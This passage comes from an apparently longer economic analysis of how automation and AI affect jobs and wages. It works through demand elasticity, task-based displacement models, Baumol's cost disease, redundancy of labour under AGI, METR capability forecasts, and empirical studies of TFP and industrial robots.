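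Elasticities also change over time. Bessen explains this with an old idea of the French engineer Jules Dupuit, that buyers have many uses for a good and value them differently. When cloth is dear, people buy one set of clothes. As it gets cheaper they buy a second set, then curtains, and sales grow quickly. Eventually they have cloth for everything they want, and further price cuts hardly matter. By fitting this model to American data, Bessen estimated the elasticity at the start and end of each industry's record:

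| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen calls these estimates very rough, but they fit the history of employment. In the nineteenth century output per hour in cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold and Americans' consumption of cotton cloth about a hundredfold, so the mills hired more people. Production jobs in mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth later fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports. An industry can therefore add jobs for a century while machines save labour, and then lose most of them while machines go on saving labour.

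Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, applies the same reasoning to AI. Output per developer grew by 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9 per cent before, but software output grew by about 9.3 per cent a year. The number of American developers rose by over 400,000 after the release of ChatGPT, to a record 2.5 million in February 2026. Cheaper software is only one reason why firms buy more of it, so these figures do not measure the elasticity of demand. Bessen says the growth could end if customers run out of uses for new software, or if AI can produce it without any human labour. In March 2026 Bessen thought that people would still have to design products and check the results for the near future, but this depends on how fast AI improves.

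The formula treats a machine as a better tool for a worker who stays. The result is less favourable if the machine takes the whole job. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems compete with people for positions. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity is 1.5, a value at which the formula predicts more jobs. At an elasticity of 4, it rises by only 0.7 points. AI does about a third of the work in both cases, but at the higher elasticity firms grow enough to employ people as well. At 1.5, most of the loss comes from firms not hiring people rather than from layoffs. People looking for work would therefore suffer most, and job-search rules apply to them.

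### Displacement and productivity effects

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) built the standard model of machines taking over part of the work. The model divides production into tasks that either people or machines can do. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and selling. The tasks lie on a line from $N-1$ to $N$, and people's advantage over machines is greatest at the upper end. Machines do everything up to a cut-off, $I$, and people do the rest. Automation raises $I$. An invention that creates new work for people raises $N$, and an obsolete task drops out at the bottom.

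The model tracks the wage bill, the total pay of all workers, which equals total income times the labour share. In the simplest version, each task always takes the same share of spending, and the labour share is just $N - I$, the share of tasks that people do. Automation changes the wage bill in two ways:

- The displacement effect lowers the labour share, because machines now do tasks that people used to do.
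- The productivity effect raises total income, because production is cheaper, and so raises demand for people in the tasks they still do.

Suppose there are 100 tasks of equal weight, and people do 60 of them and receive 60 per cent of income. Machines then take over six of those tasks, so the labour share falls to 54 per cent. The wage bill stays the same only if total income rises by 11 per cent. But if the machines cost 30 per cent less than the workers they replace, they save 30 per cent of six per cent of all costs, so income rises by about two per cent and the wage bill falls by about eight per cent.

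Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines like these "so-so technologies", and think they threaten workers more than brilliant ones do. Their example is automated customer service, which replaces staff but is often poor. For a small step of automation in this simple version, the wage bill rises only if

$$\ln\left(\frac{c_L}{c_M}\right) > \frac{1}{s},$$

where $c_L$ is what it costs to have a person do the task, $c_M$ is what the machine costs, and $s$ is the labour share. With a labour share of 60 per cent, the machine has to do the task for less than about a fifth of the worker's cost.

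*Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024) points out that people and machines are close substitutes within a single task, so a firm will hand the whole task to a machine that is only slightly cheaper. Firms can therefore automate many tasks while their costs barely fall. The same machine saves more where workers are scarce and expensive, as in ageing Germany, Japan and South Korea, and is more likely to raise the demand for labour there. Better AI increases the saving on each task but also the number of tasks that firms can automate, so in this model workers may gain or lose as AI improves.

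The example with 100 tasks keeps the total stock of machines fixed, so machines move to the new tasks from other uses. Over time, investors who see a good return will build more. If they continue until the return falls back to its old level, competition passes all of the cost saving on to workers. The average wage then rises even if the automation is only so-so, although the labour share still falls. But this result depends on years of investment and on workers who can all do each other's jobs, so a warehouse packer whose skills have lost their value may never get the higher wage.

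The effect on wages also depends on how easily AI can replace people in general. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI as a kind of capital that raises output per worker in every case. In its main scenario, AI and labour complement each other and wages rise. If AI is a perfect substitute for labour, wages fall.

Acemoglu and Restrepo do not model how a fall in the wage bill divides between jobs and pay. If pay can fall freely, everyone may keep a job and earn less, but if a minimum wage or a union contract prevents that, employers will hire fewer people. So a model of this kind can predict a serious loss for workers without predicting a fall in the employment rate. In that case, there would be fewer jobs that pay enough to live on.

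### What happens to the rest of a job

Adding up the tasks that AI can do may overstate job losses, because the tasks in a job depend on each other. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by the economist Joshua Gans, discusses a remark that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made in May 2026: if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent". A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents, for example, can improve the service by spending the time on strategy. Gans and Avi Goldfarb have modelled this as a production process in which one weak part spoils the whole, so better work on the remaining tasks is worth more.

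The elasticity formula shows how much demand must grow for Amodei's version to hold. If AI does nine-tenths of the work at almost no cost, each lawyer can handle ten times as many cases and the price falls to a tenth. All the lawyers then keep their jobs only if clients buy ten times as much legal work. With an elasticity of 0.5, about a third of the lawyers keep their jobs. Better quality would attract more clients, but it would have to attract a great many for all the lawyers to keep their jobs.

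Pay can also move in the opposite direction from employment. Gans cites work by David Autor and Neil Thompson on whether automation removes the expert or the routine part of a job. An accounting clerk whose software does the bookkeeping is left with the difficult cases, so fewer people qualify for the job and pay may rise. Satellite navigation had the opposite effect on taxi drivers, who no longer needed to know the streets. According to *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026), the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs grew by about 60 per cent between 2000 and 2018, while their pay fell relative to the average, and ride-hailing apps probably explain both changes.

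### New tasks

If displacement were the only lasting effect, two centuries of machinery would have pushed the labour share close to zero. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that this did not happen because inventions also create tasks that people do better than machines. They call this the reinstatement effect. In the example with 100 tasks, six new tasks for people would bring the labour share back from 54 to 60 per cent. New tasks also raise output, so the wage bill would end up higher than before.

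Data science is a recent example of a new occupation. The job title dates from 2008, and US statisticians recognised the occupation in 2018. By 2024 it had 246,000 workers with median pay of $113,000. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated both effects for the United States. From 1947 to 1987 displacement lowered labour demand by 0.48 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent. From 1987 to 2017 displacement lowered it by 0.70 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.35 per cent. They inferred these figures from changes in each industry's labour share, counting any fall that wages and machine prices could not explain as displacement and any unexplained rise as new tasks. They acknowledge that a rise in firms' market power,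 which would also lower the labour share, could distort the results.

New tasks may not help the people machines displaced. After 1980, automation mostly replaced factory and clerical workers without degrees, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs. Other growing employers wanted skills that almost anyone has. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and the large supply of workers kept pay low.

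The task model also doesn't guarantee that new tasks will appear. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people have the advantage in the newest tasks, but $N$ rises only if somebody invents such tasks. Cheaper labour gives firms a reason to try. But Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that US taxes favour machines over staff, and that large technology companies concentrate on removing people from production. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson make much the same argument about AI, though they think it could do more to extend workers' skills than to replace them.

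### Why workers moved into services

An industry that sheds workers may still create jobs elsewhere. Autor and Salomons (2018) describe how in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?* Besides the industry's own extra sales, its business customers may expand because their supplies cost less, people may spend what they save on something else, and higher incomes may raise demand generally. Across 19 rich countries, they found that these effects made up for the jobs lost but not for the fall in the labour share.

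William Baumol explained in 1967 why many of the new jobs are in work that machines hardly speed up. His example was a half-hour piece for five horn players, which takes two and a half hours of labour however productive factories become. The players' pay has to keep up with factory pay, or they will leave for the factories. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

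Suppose 100 people live in a village. Half of them make goods and half look after others, each producing one unit a day, and the villagers always want goods and care in equal amounts. If machines quadruple output per worker in goods, 20 people can make 80 units of goods while the other 80 provide 80 units of care. Goods become cheaper relative to care, everyone still works, and everyone has 60 per cent more of both. If output per worker in goods quadruples again, only about six people make goods, and the rest provide care. Consumption then rises by just 18 per cent, because almost all the labour is in care, where output per worker has not changed.

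This depends on the villagers wanting care that goods cannot replace. Autor and Salomons state the condition more generally: the outputs must not be close substitutes. In music the condition partly fails, since one recording can serve millions of listeners, and musicians keep the work only to the extent that audiences want live performance. Baumol wrote that the two kinds of activity differed in degree, and that a "complete revolution" in teaching could raise its productivity too. AI that teaches or gives medical advice may bring about such a revolution. If it does, the services that took in workers from farms and factories would also need fewer workers.

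Between 1850 and 1870, horse-drawn reapers and harvesters helped cut the labour share in United States farming from 33 to 17 per cent, when farming was about a third of the economy. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that total labour demand still rose, because activity moved to industry, which spent far more of its income on workers and was creating new tasks. The labour share in industry rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent in 1890. The later move from factories to services has not had the same effect, because the two sectors now have similar labour shares.

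### What the models settle

The general features of a competitive market are not enough to deduce that automation will not permanently reduce jobs or hours, though Nieswandt writes that they are. Employment in the same competitive market rises at an elasticity of 1.5 and falls at 0.5, and the same task model gives a higher or lower wage bill depending on how cheap the machines are and how many new tasks appear. For the same reason, Fuller and the Triple Revolution committee could not deduce fewer jobs from higher productivity. Step 2 of the argument does not follow from step 1, but it may still be true.

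Whether automation means far fewer workers are needed depends on facts that the models take as given, such as how much more people buy when prices fall, how many new tasks appear, and whether displaced workers can do them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that the effect on jobs depends on demand, on how much of the work machines take over, and on new tasks. The record since 1850 is encouraging on all of these, but throughout that period people still did some tasks better than machines. Bessen's formula stops working when machines replace people completely, because selling more shoes then requires more robots but no more workers.

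## Models in which machines can do almost all work

When a machine can do a whole job, its cost limits what anyone will pay a person to do it. Suppose a clerk earns 15 dollars an hour and processes 20 forms in that time, and a machine can process 20 forms for 3 dollars. The employer would save 12 dollars an hour by switching to the machine, so the clerk can keep the job only by accepting 3 dollars an hour or less.

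This wage ceiling applies to each job separately. If no machine lays bricks, a clerk who knows how to lay them can still earn a bricklayer's pay. Write $c_j$ for what it costs a machine to match an hour of a person's work in job $j$, and treat $c_j$ as infinite if no machine can do the job. The person's hourly wage $w$ then satisfies

$$w \le \max_j c_j.$$

For two centuries, most displaced workers could find some other job that machines did badly or not at all. If machines can do every job, no worker can earn more than it costs to have a machine do the same work, and that limit falls as machines get cheaper.

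Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, separate several conditions that people often treat as one:

| Condition | What it means | Effect on wages |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-saving progress | New technology lowers the demand for labour at given prices | Wages fall while output grows |
| Perfect substitutability | Enough machines could replace any amount of labour | None yet, if the machines cost more than workers |
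| Strong redundancy | Machines do every valuable task for less than it costs to keep a worker alive | Nobody can live on a market wage |
| Weak redundancy | The market wage is below subsistence, although some jobs still need people | Nobody can live on a market wage |

To illustrate weak redundancy, Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy in which somebody has to press the "on" switch of the machines every morning. Labour is essential there, but one person supplies enough of it, and everyone else competes for work that pays less than subsistence. Neither kind of redundancy relies on the lump-of-labour fallacy that the number of jobs is fixed. Both mean that pay is too low to live on, however many jobs there are.

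Korinek and Juelfs also estimate how long the cost of a machine that replaces one worker would take to fall from $c_m$ to the worker's cost of subsistence, $c_0$. If the machine's cost halves every two years, this takes $2\log_2(c_m/c_0)$ years. Even if the machine cost a billion dollars at first and the worker needed 1,000 dollars to live, it would take about 40 years.

### Why comparative advantage may not be enough

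A common reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, as a poor country does when it trades with a rich one. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals an hour, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up five reports for each meal it cooks, while a person gives up only half a report. While machines are scarce, it is more efficient for them to write and for people to cook. A person can then earn up to the value of ten reports an hour by cooking, ten times what they could earn by writing.

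The wage ceiling still applies in this example, but it is high because taking a machine away from its other work is expensive. As the number of machines grows, reports get cheaper and some machines start cooking. The cook's hourly wage is then a tenth of the hourly cost of a machine, so it falls as machines get cheaper. But if labour were the only cost of a meal, an hour's wage would still buy two meals.

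Meals also need ingredients, which take land and energy. Suppose the owners of machines want the same land for data centres and solar panels, and rents rise until ingredients make up nine-tenths of the price of a meal. The cook's work is then worth a tenth of each meal, so a cook who makes two meals an hour earns a fifth of a meal per hour. A ten-hour day buys two meals and leaves nothing for housing, even though the cook's comparative advantage has not changed.

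Korinek and Juelfs point out that trade theorists take a country's workers as given and do not usually ask whether those workers earn enough to live on. They quote Wassily Leontief's comparison of workers with the horses that tractors replaced on farms. A farm horse was still better at ploughing than at anything else, but its work was no longer worth the cost of its feed.

### Who should stop working first

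Korinek and Juelfs also work out how a society should divide the work that remains. They start with one person, whose welfare is

$$u(c - c_0) + v(1 - \ell),$$

where $c$ is consumption, $c_0$ is subsistence and $\ell$ is the share of available time spent working. Each extra unit of consumption or leisure adds less than the one before. Consumption is $w\ell + T$, where $w$ is what the person would produce by working all the time and $T$ is income from other sources, such as a benefit or a share in the machines. If $T$ already covers subsistence, work is worth starting only if

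$$w\,u'(T - c_0) > v'(1),$$

which means that the extra consumption is worth more than the lost leisure. If $u$ and $v$ are both logarithms, this reduces to $w > T - c_0$. Someone who needs 10,000 dollars a year to survive and receives 40,000 should then work only if $w$ is above 30,000. Machines can push people below this threshold by lowering $w$ or by raising $T$.

Korinek and Juelfs imagine a planner who wants the greatest total welfare for a whole population and can move income freely between people. If everyone has the same tastes, the planner gives everyone the same consumption. An hour of leisure is worth as much to a person who hands out leaflets as to a surgeon, but the surgeon's hour of work produces far more. The planner therefore phases out work gradually, beginning with people with low productivity and low job satisfaction. Korinek and Juelfs contrast this with welfare systems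 that force people with low productivity to work.

This result is a benchmark rather than a policy. The planner knows how productive each person is, and surgeons keep working even though they consume no more than people who have stopped working. A real government has to pay for $T$ with taxes, which people can partly avoid by working less. The planner also considers only total welfare, so the result does not depend on whether surgeons think the arrangement is fair.

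Korinek and Juelfs accept that some people enjoy their work, that work may support friendships and political stability, and that people may underrate what it does for them. Any of these could justify encouraging work, although Korinek and Juelfs expect society to find better ways to provide the same benefits in the long run. Even without full automation, while wages still matter, they would target benefits at people in need and drop the work condition. They add that generous benefits reduce the supply of labour and so raise wages, possibly back above subsistence in a case of weak redundancy.

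### Wages when computing power does the essential work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, calculates where wages would settle in an economy where machines can do almost all work. Restrepo assumes that computing power grows without limit and that there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as knowing how to do every valuable kind of work with a finite amount of computing power. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that growth stalls or prices explode unless there is more and more of it. Restrepo's examples include logistics, science, and producing food and energy. Other work, such as crafts and hospitality, is supplementary, meaning that the economy can keep growing without more of it.

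In the long run machines do all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. The number of people is fixed while computing power grows, so any essential task left entirely to people would hold back everything else. Comparative advantage does not reserve any of this work for people. Restrepo notes that Ricardo's theory requires only one of two trading countries to specialise. If one is much larger, as computing power eventually is compared with human labour, it makes both goods and its costs set the prices.

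If all work is a bottleneck, output eventually becomes

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s \text{CEU}_s H_s\right),$$

where $Q$ is total computing power, $A$ is output per unit of it, and $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$. $\text{CEU}_s$ is the computing power it takes to replace one of those people in the task where replacing them is most demanding. Each worker adds $A \times \text{CEU}_s$ to output, and that is the wage. This is the same ceiling as the clerk's 3 dollars, expressed in computing power. People who do supplementary work earn less than this, because otherwise it would pay to automate them. Total wages therefore stay bounded while $Q$ grows, and the labour share falls towards zero.

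Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between $10^{15}$ and $10^{18}$ operations a second, and that all the computers in the economy perform about $10^{21}$ (a 2023 figure), as many as between a thousand and a million brains. If AI needed as much computing power as a brain, it would be very scarce at first, and wages could stay high for a long time. But Restrepo also cites an estimate that computing power could eventually reach $10^{54}$ operations a second, which would make the computing power of all human brains together negligible.

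Restrepo concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much after AGI as before, because a competitive economy could always set aside a zone where people produce in the old way. The argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is scarce too, people in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the combined income from labour and land would still rise, but that would not help workers who own no land.

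In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue that the gains to workers are much less certain. Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy with no computing power, but today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose if it went further. They also doubt that pay would match the model's predictions if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

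The path to this end state matters to current workers. In Restrepo's model, if computing power is the limit, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If the limit is what AI is capable of, firms automate each task as soon as a new system can do it, and the pay of people with a given skill drops suddenly when the last of their tasks is automated. Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation in a working paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). If automation is slow enough, wages may rise forever.

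Restrepo's title refers to the difference between today's economy, which would collapse if half of all workers stopped working, and the AGI economy, where output would barely change. People there may well have jobs and decent wages, but requiring them to look for work would add almost nothing to total consumption.

### When labour income collapses

Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, but that growth requires investment. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation can finance itself. At first, part of the money comes from workers' savings, which shrink if workers lose income. "Breakaway" is the point at which savings out of capital and AI income cover all the investment that further automation requires. An economy can reach this point while people still do many of the tasks.

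Whether workers still earn much is a separate question. As automation approaches completion in the model, total labour income becomes proportional to

$$(1-\beta)\,a^{\theta}\,h.$$

Here $1-\beta$ is the share of tasks that still need people, $a^{\theta}$ measures how much AI raises their productivity in those tasks, and $h$ represents growth in everything else they work with. Labour income falls to zero if and only if the cumulative decline in $1-\beta$ exceeds the cumulative growth of the other two terms by a margin that increases without limit.

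For example, suppose the share of tasks that need people shrinks by 10 per cent a year, AI raises the value of the remaining work by 4 per cent a year, and other growth adds 3 per cent. Labour income then falls by about 3 per cent a year and halves roughly every 23 years. If AI added 8 per cent instead of 4, labour income would rise, even as the share of tasks that need people shrank towards zero.

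Edhan and Hellman assume that a job needs a person until machines can do all of its core tasks, so in their model jobs at first disappear more slowly than tasks. If each job has five core tasks, chosen at random, and machines can do 90 per cent of all tasks, about 41 per cent of jobs still need a person. At 99 per cent, about 5 per cent do. In the example with falling labour income, the number of jobs eventually shrinks by about 10 per cent a year while average pay per remaining job grows by about 7 per cent. So a few people may have better-paid jobs than ever while total labour income falls towards zero.

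However, the model implies that the wage per unit of labour falls to zero if the supply of labour stays constant. Rising pay per job would therefore leave a minority of workers well off only if something, such as a licence or a rare skill, kept everyone else from competing for the same jobs. Jobs would then be scarce, and job-search rules would achieve little.

### Layoffs that destroy customers

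Even before machines can do everything, firms may automate faster than is good for them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, models an industry whose workers are also its customers. Suppose, using the paper's proportions, that a worker costs 100 dollars a day and AI does the same job for 30. The replaced worker gets 30 dollars back from a new job or benefits and would have spent half of the missing 70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses 35 dollars of sales. If seven equal firms share the market, the firm that replaced the worker saves 70 dollars but loses only 5 in sales, while its rivals lose the other 30.

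Automation also gets harder as it proceeds. If installing AI in one more job costs a dollar for every per cent of jobs already automated, each firm automates until that cost reaches 65 dollars, replacing 65 per cent of its workers. The seven firms would earn the most if they all stopped at 35 per cent, where automation adds about 6 dollars a day to profit per original job, compared with less than 2 dollars at 65 per cent. Every firm can foresee this, but none gains by holding back alone. A monopolist would stop at 35 per cent because it would bear the whole loss of sales.

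In this model, firms still automate too much when wages fall and new firms enter, and a basic income does not change how much each firm automates. If displaced workers move to better-paid jobs, firms instead automate too little.

The layoff trap result depends on money leaving the industry. In the main version, owners spend nothing on the industry's products, and the gap narrows when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let them spend some of their profits there. For the economy as a whole, Korinek and Juelfs reject the idea that production needs wage-earners to buy the output, because owners and people on benefits can buy things too, and machines can make goods for other machines to use. The layoff trap also leaves out a gain to buyers outside the industry. The industry's output stays the same however much it automates, so these buyers get the same goods at a lower price. The model is better evidence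 that firms may shed workers too quickly than that automation makes everyone poorer.

### Work that may stay with people

Many people expect customers to keep wanting people to provide some services. Korinek and Juelfs call jobs of this kind "nostalgic" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They think these jobs will last only if customers can tell people from machines, still prefer people when the machines are better, and have enough income to pay for human work. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a superhuman medical system because it lacked the human touch.

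Thompson and colleagues respond that computing power cannot replace athletes, because spectators want to see human struggle and achievement. If the same holds for a wide range of services, the wage ceiling disappears in those jobs. Suppose people spend a tenth of their income on services in which human labour is the only cost. Workers then receive a tenth of national income. If AI makes the country ten times as rich, that tenth equals today's national income, which is more than workers now earn. This result requires people to keep spending the same share of their growing income on human services, rather than just buying the same number of concerts and haircuts as before, and nobody knows which they would do.

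Some essential tasks may also be impossible to automate, contrary to Restrepo's assumption. The people who do them would become scarce and highly paid. But this would protect wages generally only if many people do these tasks and most workers can learn them. An economy that needs only a few thousand specialists is close to the one in which a single person presses the "on" switch. Scarce materials such as rare earths could also slow growth, as Thompson and colleagues point out, but the owners of those materials would collect the gains.

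Physical work may take longer to automate, since robots need bodies as well as software. If 80 million Americans do mainly hands-on work and it takes one robot to replace each of them, building the robots would take eight years at ten million a year, which is about how many cars and trucks US factories make now. Cost is another obstacle. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that people will remain cheaper than computer vision systems at some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year.

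They also show that the price of a given amount of chip performance fell by only 8 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013, compared with 48 per cent a year from 1994 to 2004. That is much slower than the halving every two years that Korinek and Juelfs assume. But Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms improved language models as much as 22,000 times more computing power would have, and more efficient hardware added a factor of 45. Together these make a roughly millionfold gain in nine years, which Korinek and Juelfs assumed would take 40. These figures are for training AI systems, and robots may not improve as fast.

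Governments could also reserve jobs for people by law. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI systems from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care. A law like this removes the wage ceiling in that job, because the cheaper competitor is illegal. But if a machine would do equally well for 3 dollars what a therapist does for 100, the other 97 dollars are in effect a benefit with a work requirement, and the patients pay it. Where machines would do better, reserving the job for people also means worse results. Korinek and Juelfs expect that self-driving cars may kill far fewer people than human drivers do, and that insisting on human drivers could then seem brutish.

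### How near this case may be

The most widely cited measure of progress towards machines that can do almost all work is the time horizon of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 it was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it would reach a month of full-time work in the second half of 2027 and a year of full-time work in 2028.

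Criticisms of the measure cast more doubt on its level than on its trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. At the present pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in about four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the early progress look less impressive but has little bearing on the recent trend.

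The kind of task matters more. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks whose answers a computer can check, and developers can train AI on such tasks by trial and error. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress in programming and mathematics but cautioned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much ordinary work, such as managing staff or calming a patient, is hard to check by computer.

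Forecasters disagree widely about when machines will be able to do almost all work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before this update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected such an AI researcher soonest, gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters brought their dates forward mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

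The researcher Ege Erdil argued for a much longer timeline in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Even if Lifland and colleagues are right about AI research, full automation could come later, because an AI system that outperforms every AI researcher does not yet fit pipes or wash patients. The wage ceiling applies to those jobs only once there are enough robots that cost less than the people doing them.

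## Statistical studies of earlier waves of automation

Economists have measured what happened to jobs and pay as machines took over much factory and office work before generative AI arrived in late 2022. The main studies use data that end between 2007 and 2018, and they test step 2 of the argument for a period when each machine did only a narrow range of tasks.

### Jobs and the labour share in 19 countries

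In the broadest of these studies, Autor and Salomons followed 28 industries in 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007. They measured technical progress by total factor productivity (TFP), the growth in output not explained by extra labour and capital. TFP rises when a firm replaces clerks with cheaper software, but also when it lays out a warehouse more efficiently, so it covers more than automation.

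A country's own figures for total factor productivity (TFP) are a poor guide to technological progress here, because statisticians use the labour share to calculate them and because local booms and strikes affect them. Autor and Salomons therefore measured progress in, say, the French chemical industry by the average TFP growth of chemical industries in the other countries. That average reflects new processes, which tend to spread across rich countries, but a French strike has little effect on it.

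When this measure rose by 2.6 per cent, employment in the industry fell by about 1 per cent over the next five years, compared with other industries. Its output rose by about 1.2 per cent and its prices fell. Customers bought more of the cheaper product, but not enough to prevent the fall in employment, as the elasticity formula predicts when the elasticity is below 1.

On their own, these losses would have cut employment by about 8 per cent over the 37 years. But productivity growth in one industry also creates jobs in others. Autor and Salomons estimated each of these effects separately, using tables of which industries supply which. The results are in per cent a year:

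| Where TFP growth has its effect | Jobs | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| In the industry that becomes more productive | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| In industries that buy from it | +0.35 | −0.01 |
| In industries that supply it | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| In all industries, through higher total income | +0.30 | −0.02 |
| Through changes in the relative size of industries | | −0.05 |
| Total | +0.48 | −0.27 |

Over the whole period, technical progress would have raised the number of jobs by nearly 20 per cent and lowered the labour share by about six percentage points, from about 67 per cent. Total hours of work in these countries grew by roughly 1.5 per cent a year, so technical progress would account for about a third of the growth. Larger populations and more women in paid work presumably account for much of the rest.

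Jobs recovered because businesses elsewhere expanded, but an expanding business usually hires people and buys machines in much the same proportions as before, so it adds jobs without paying a larger share of its income to workers. The link between growth in total factor productivity (TFP) and a falling labour share was absent in the 1970s and appeared after 1980, which suggests that newer technology replaced workers more than older technology did. The link does not explain why the labour share fell fastest after 2000, when TFP growth had slowed.

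In comments published with Autor and Salomons's paper, two economists doubted that these estimates show cause and effect. John Haltiwanger pointed out that total factor productivity (TFP) fell in 45 per cent of the industries in the US data, even over several decades. Technology seldom gets worse, so TFP must also reflect measurement errors, regulation and mines that are running out. Richard Rogerson objected that other changes, such as the growth of trade, affected particular industries in particular countries and could be mistaken for effects of technology. He also showed that in a standard model where the income and substitution effects of higher pay cancel out, total employment does not depend on productivity.

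The effect of higher total income is probably the least reliable estimate. It relies on the fact that an industry's employment tends to grow by about 0.6 per cent when output in the rest of the economy grows by 1 per cent, but an influx of new workers would produce the same pattern without any new technology. If we leave this effect out, the total effect on jobs is still positive, at about 0.18 per cent a year or 7 per cent over the period. In Rogerson's model the total would be zero. Neither figure is close to the large fall in employment that step 2 predicts.

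### Industrial robots

Other economists have studied industrial robots, which replace people more directly than most kinds of progress that raise TFP. The International Federation of Robotics defines an industrial robot as a machine that needs no operator and that engineers can reprogram for different manual jobs, such as welding, painting or packing, so looms and lifts do not count.

Graetz and Michaels (2015), in *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?*, compared 14 industries, most of them in manufacturing, across 17 rich countries between 1993 and 2007. Productivity and wages grew faster in industries that added more robots, while total hours did not change significantly. The published version, *Robots at Work* (2018), estimates that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour. According to *Robots at work*, a summary by the German labour economics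 institute IZA, low-skilled workers lost hours and pay, middle-skilled workers lost less, and high-skilled workers lost nothing.

Part of the effects attributed to robots may reflect other differences between industries. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, found that the effects appear only when industries with many robots are compared with industries that have hardly any. Among the industries that adopted many robots, adopting more was not associated with the same effects.

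Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared places instead. They divided the United States into 722 commuting zones, areas in which most people both live and work, and calculated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries:

$$\text{exposure}_z = \sum_j \frac{L_{jz}}{L_z} \times \frac{\Delta R_j}{L_j}.$$

Here $L_{jz}/L_z$ is the share of zone $z$'s workers in industry $j$ before robots were introduced, and $\Delta R_j/L_j$ is the number of robots industry $j$ added per thousand workers. If 40 per cent of a town's workers make cars, carmakers add ten robots per thousand workers and no other local industry adds any, the town's exposure is 4. American firms may buy robots because they are in trouble for some other reason, so Acemoglu and Restrepo based their estimates on how many robots each industry added in European countries that were ahead of the United States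 in adopting them.

US industry added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. In a commuting zone with that exposure, the employment rate fell by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 per cent, compared with a zone that had none. There are roughly 1,650 adults for every thousand workers, so this amounts to about six jobs lost per robot. Some of these jobs were in shops, building firms and personal services, which lost customers when factory workers lost income.

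A comparison of zones cannot detect gains that all zones share, such as lower car prices from the use of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated these gains with a model in which zones trade with each other and share in the profits. With the gains included, the national loss is about 3.3 jobs per robot, and each extra robot per thousand workers lowers the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. The national estimate is less certain than the local one because it depends on the model.

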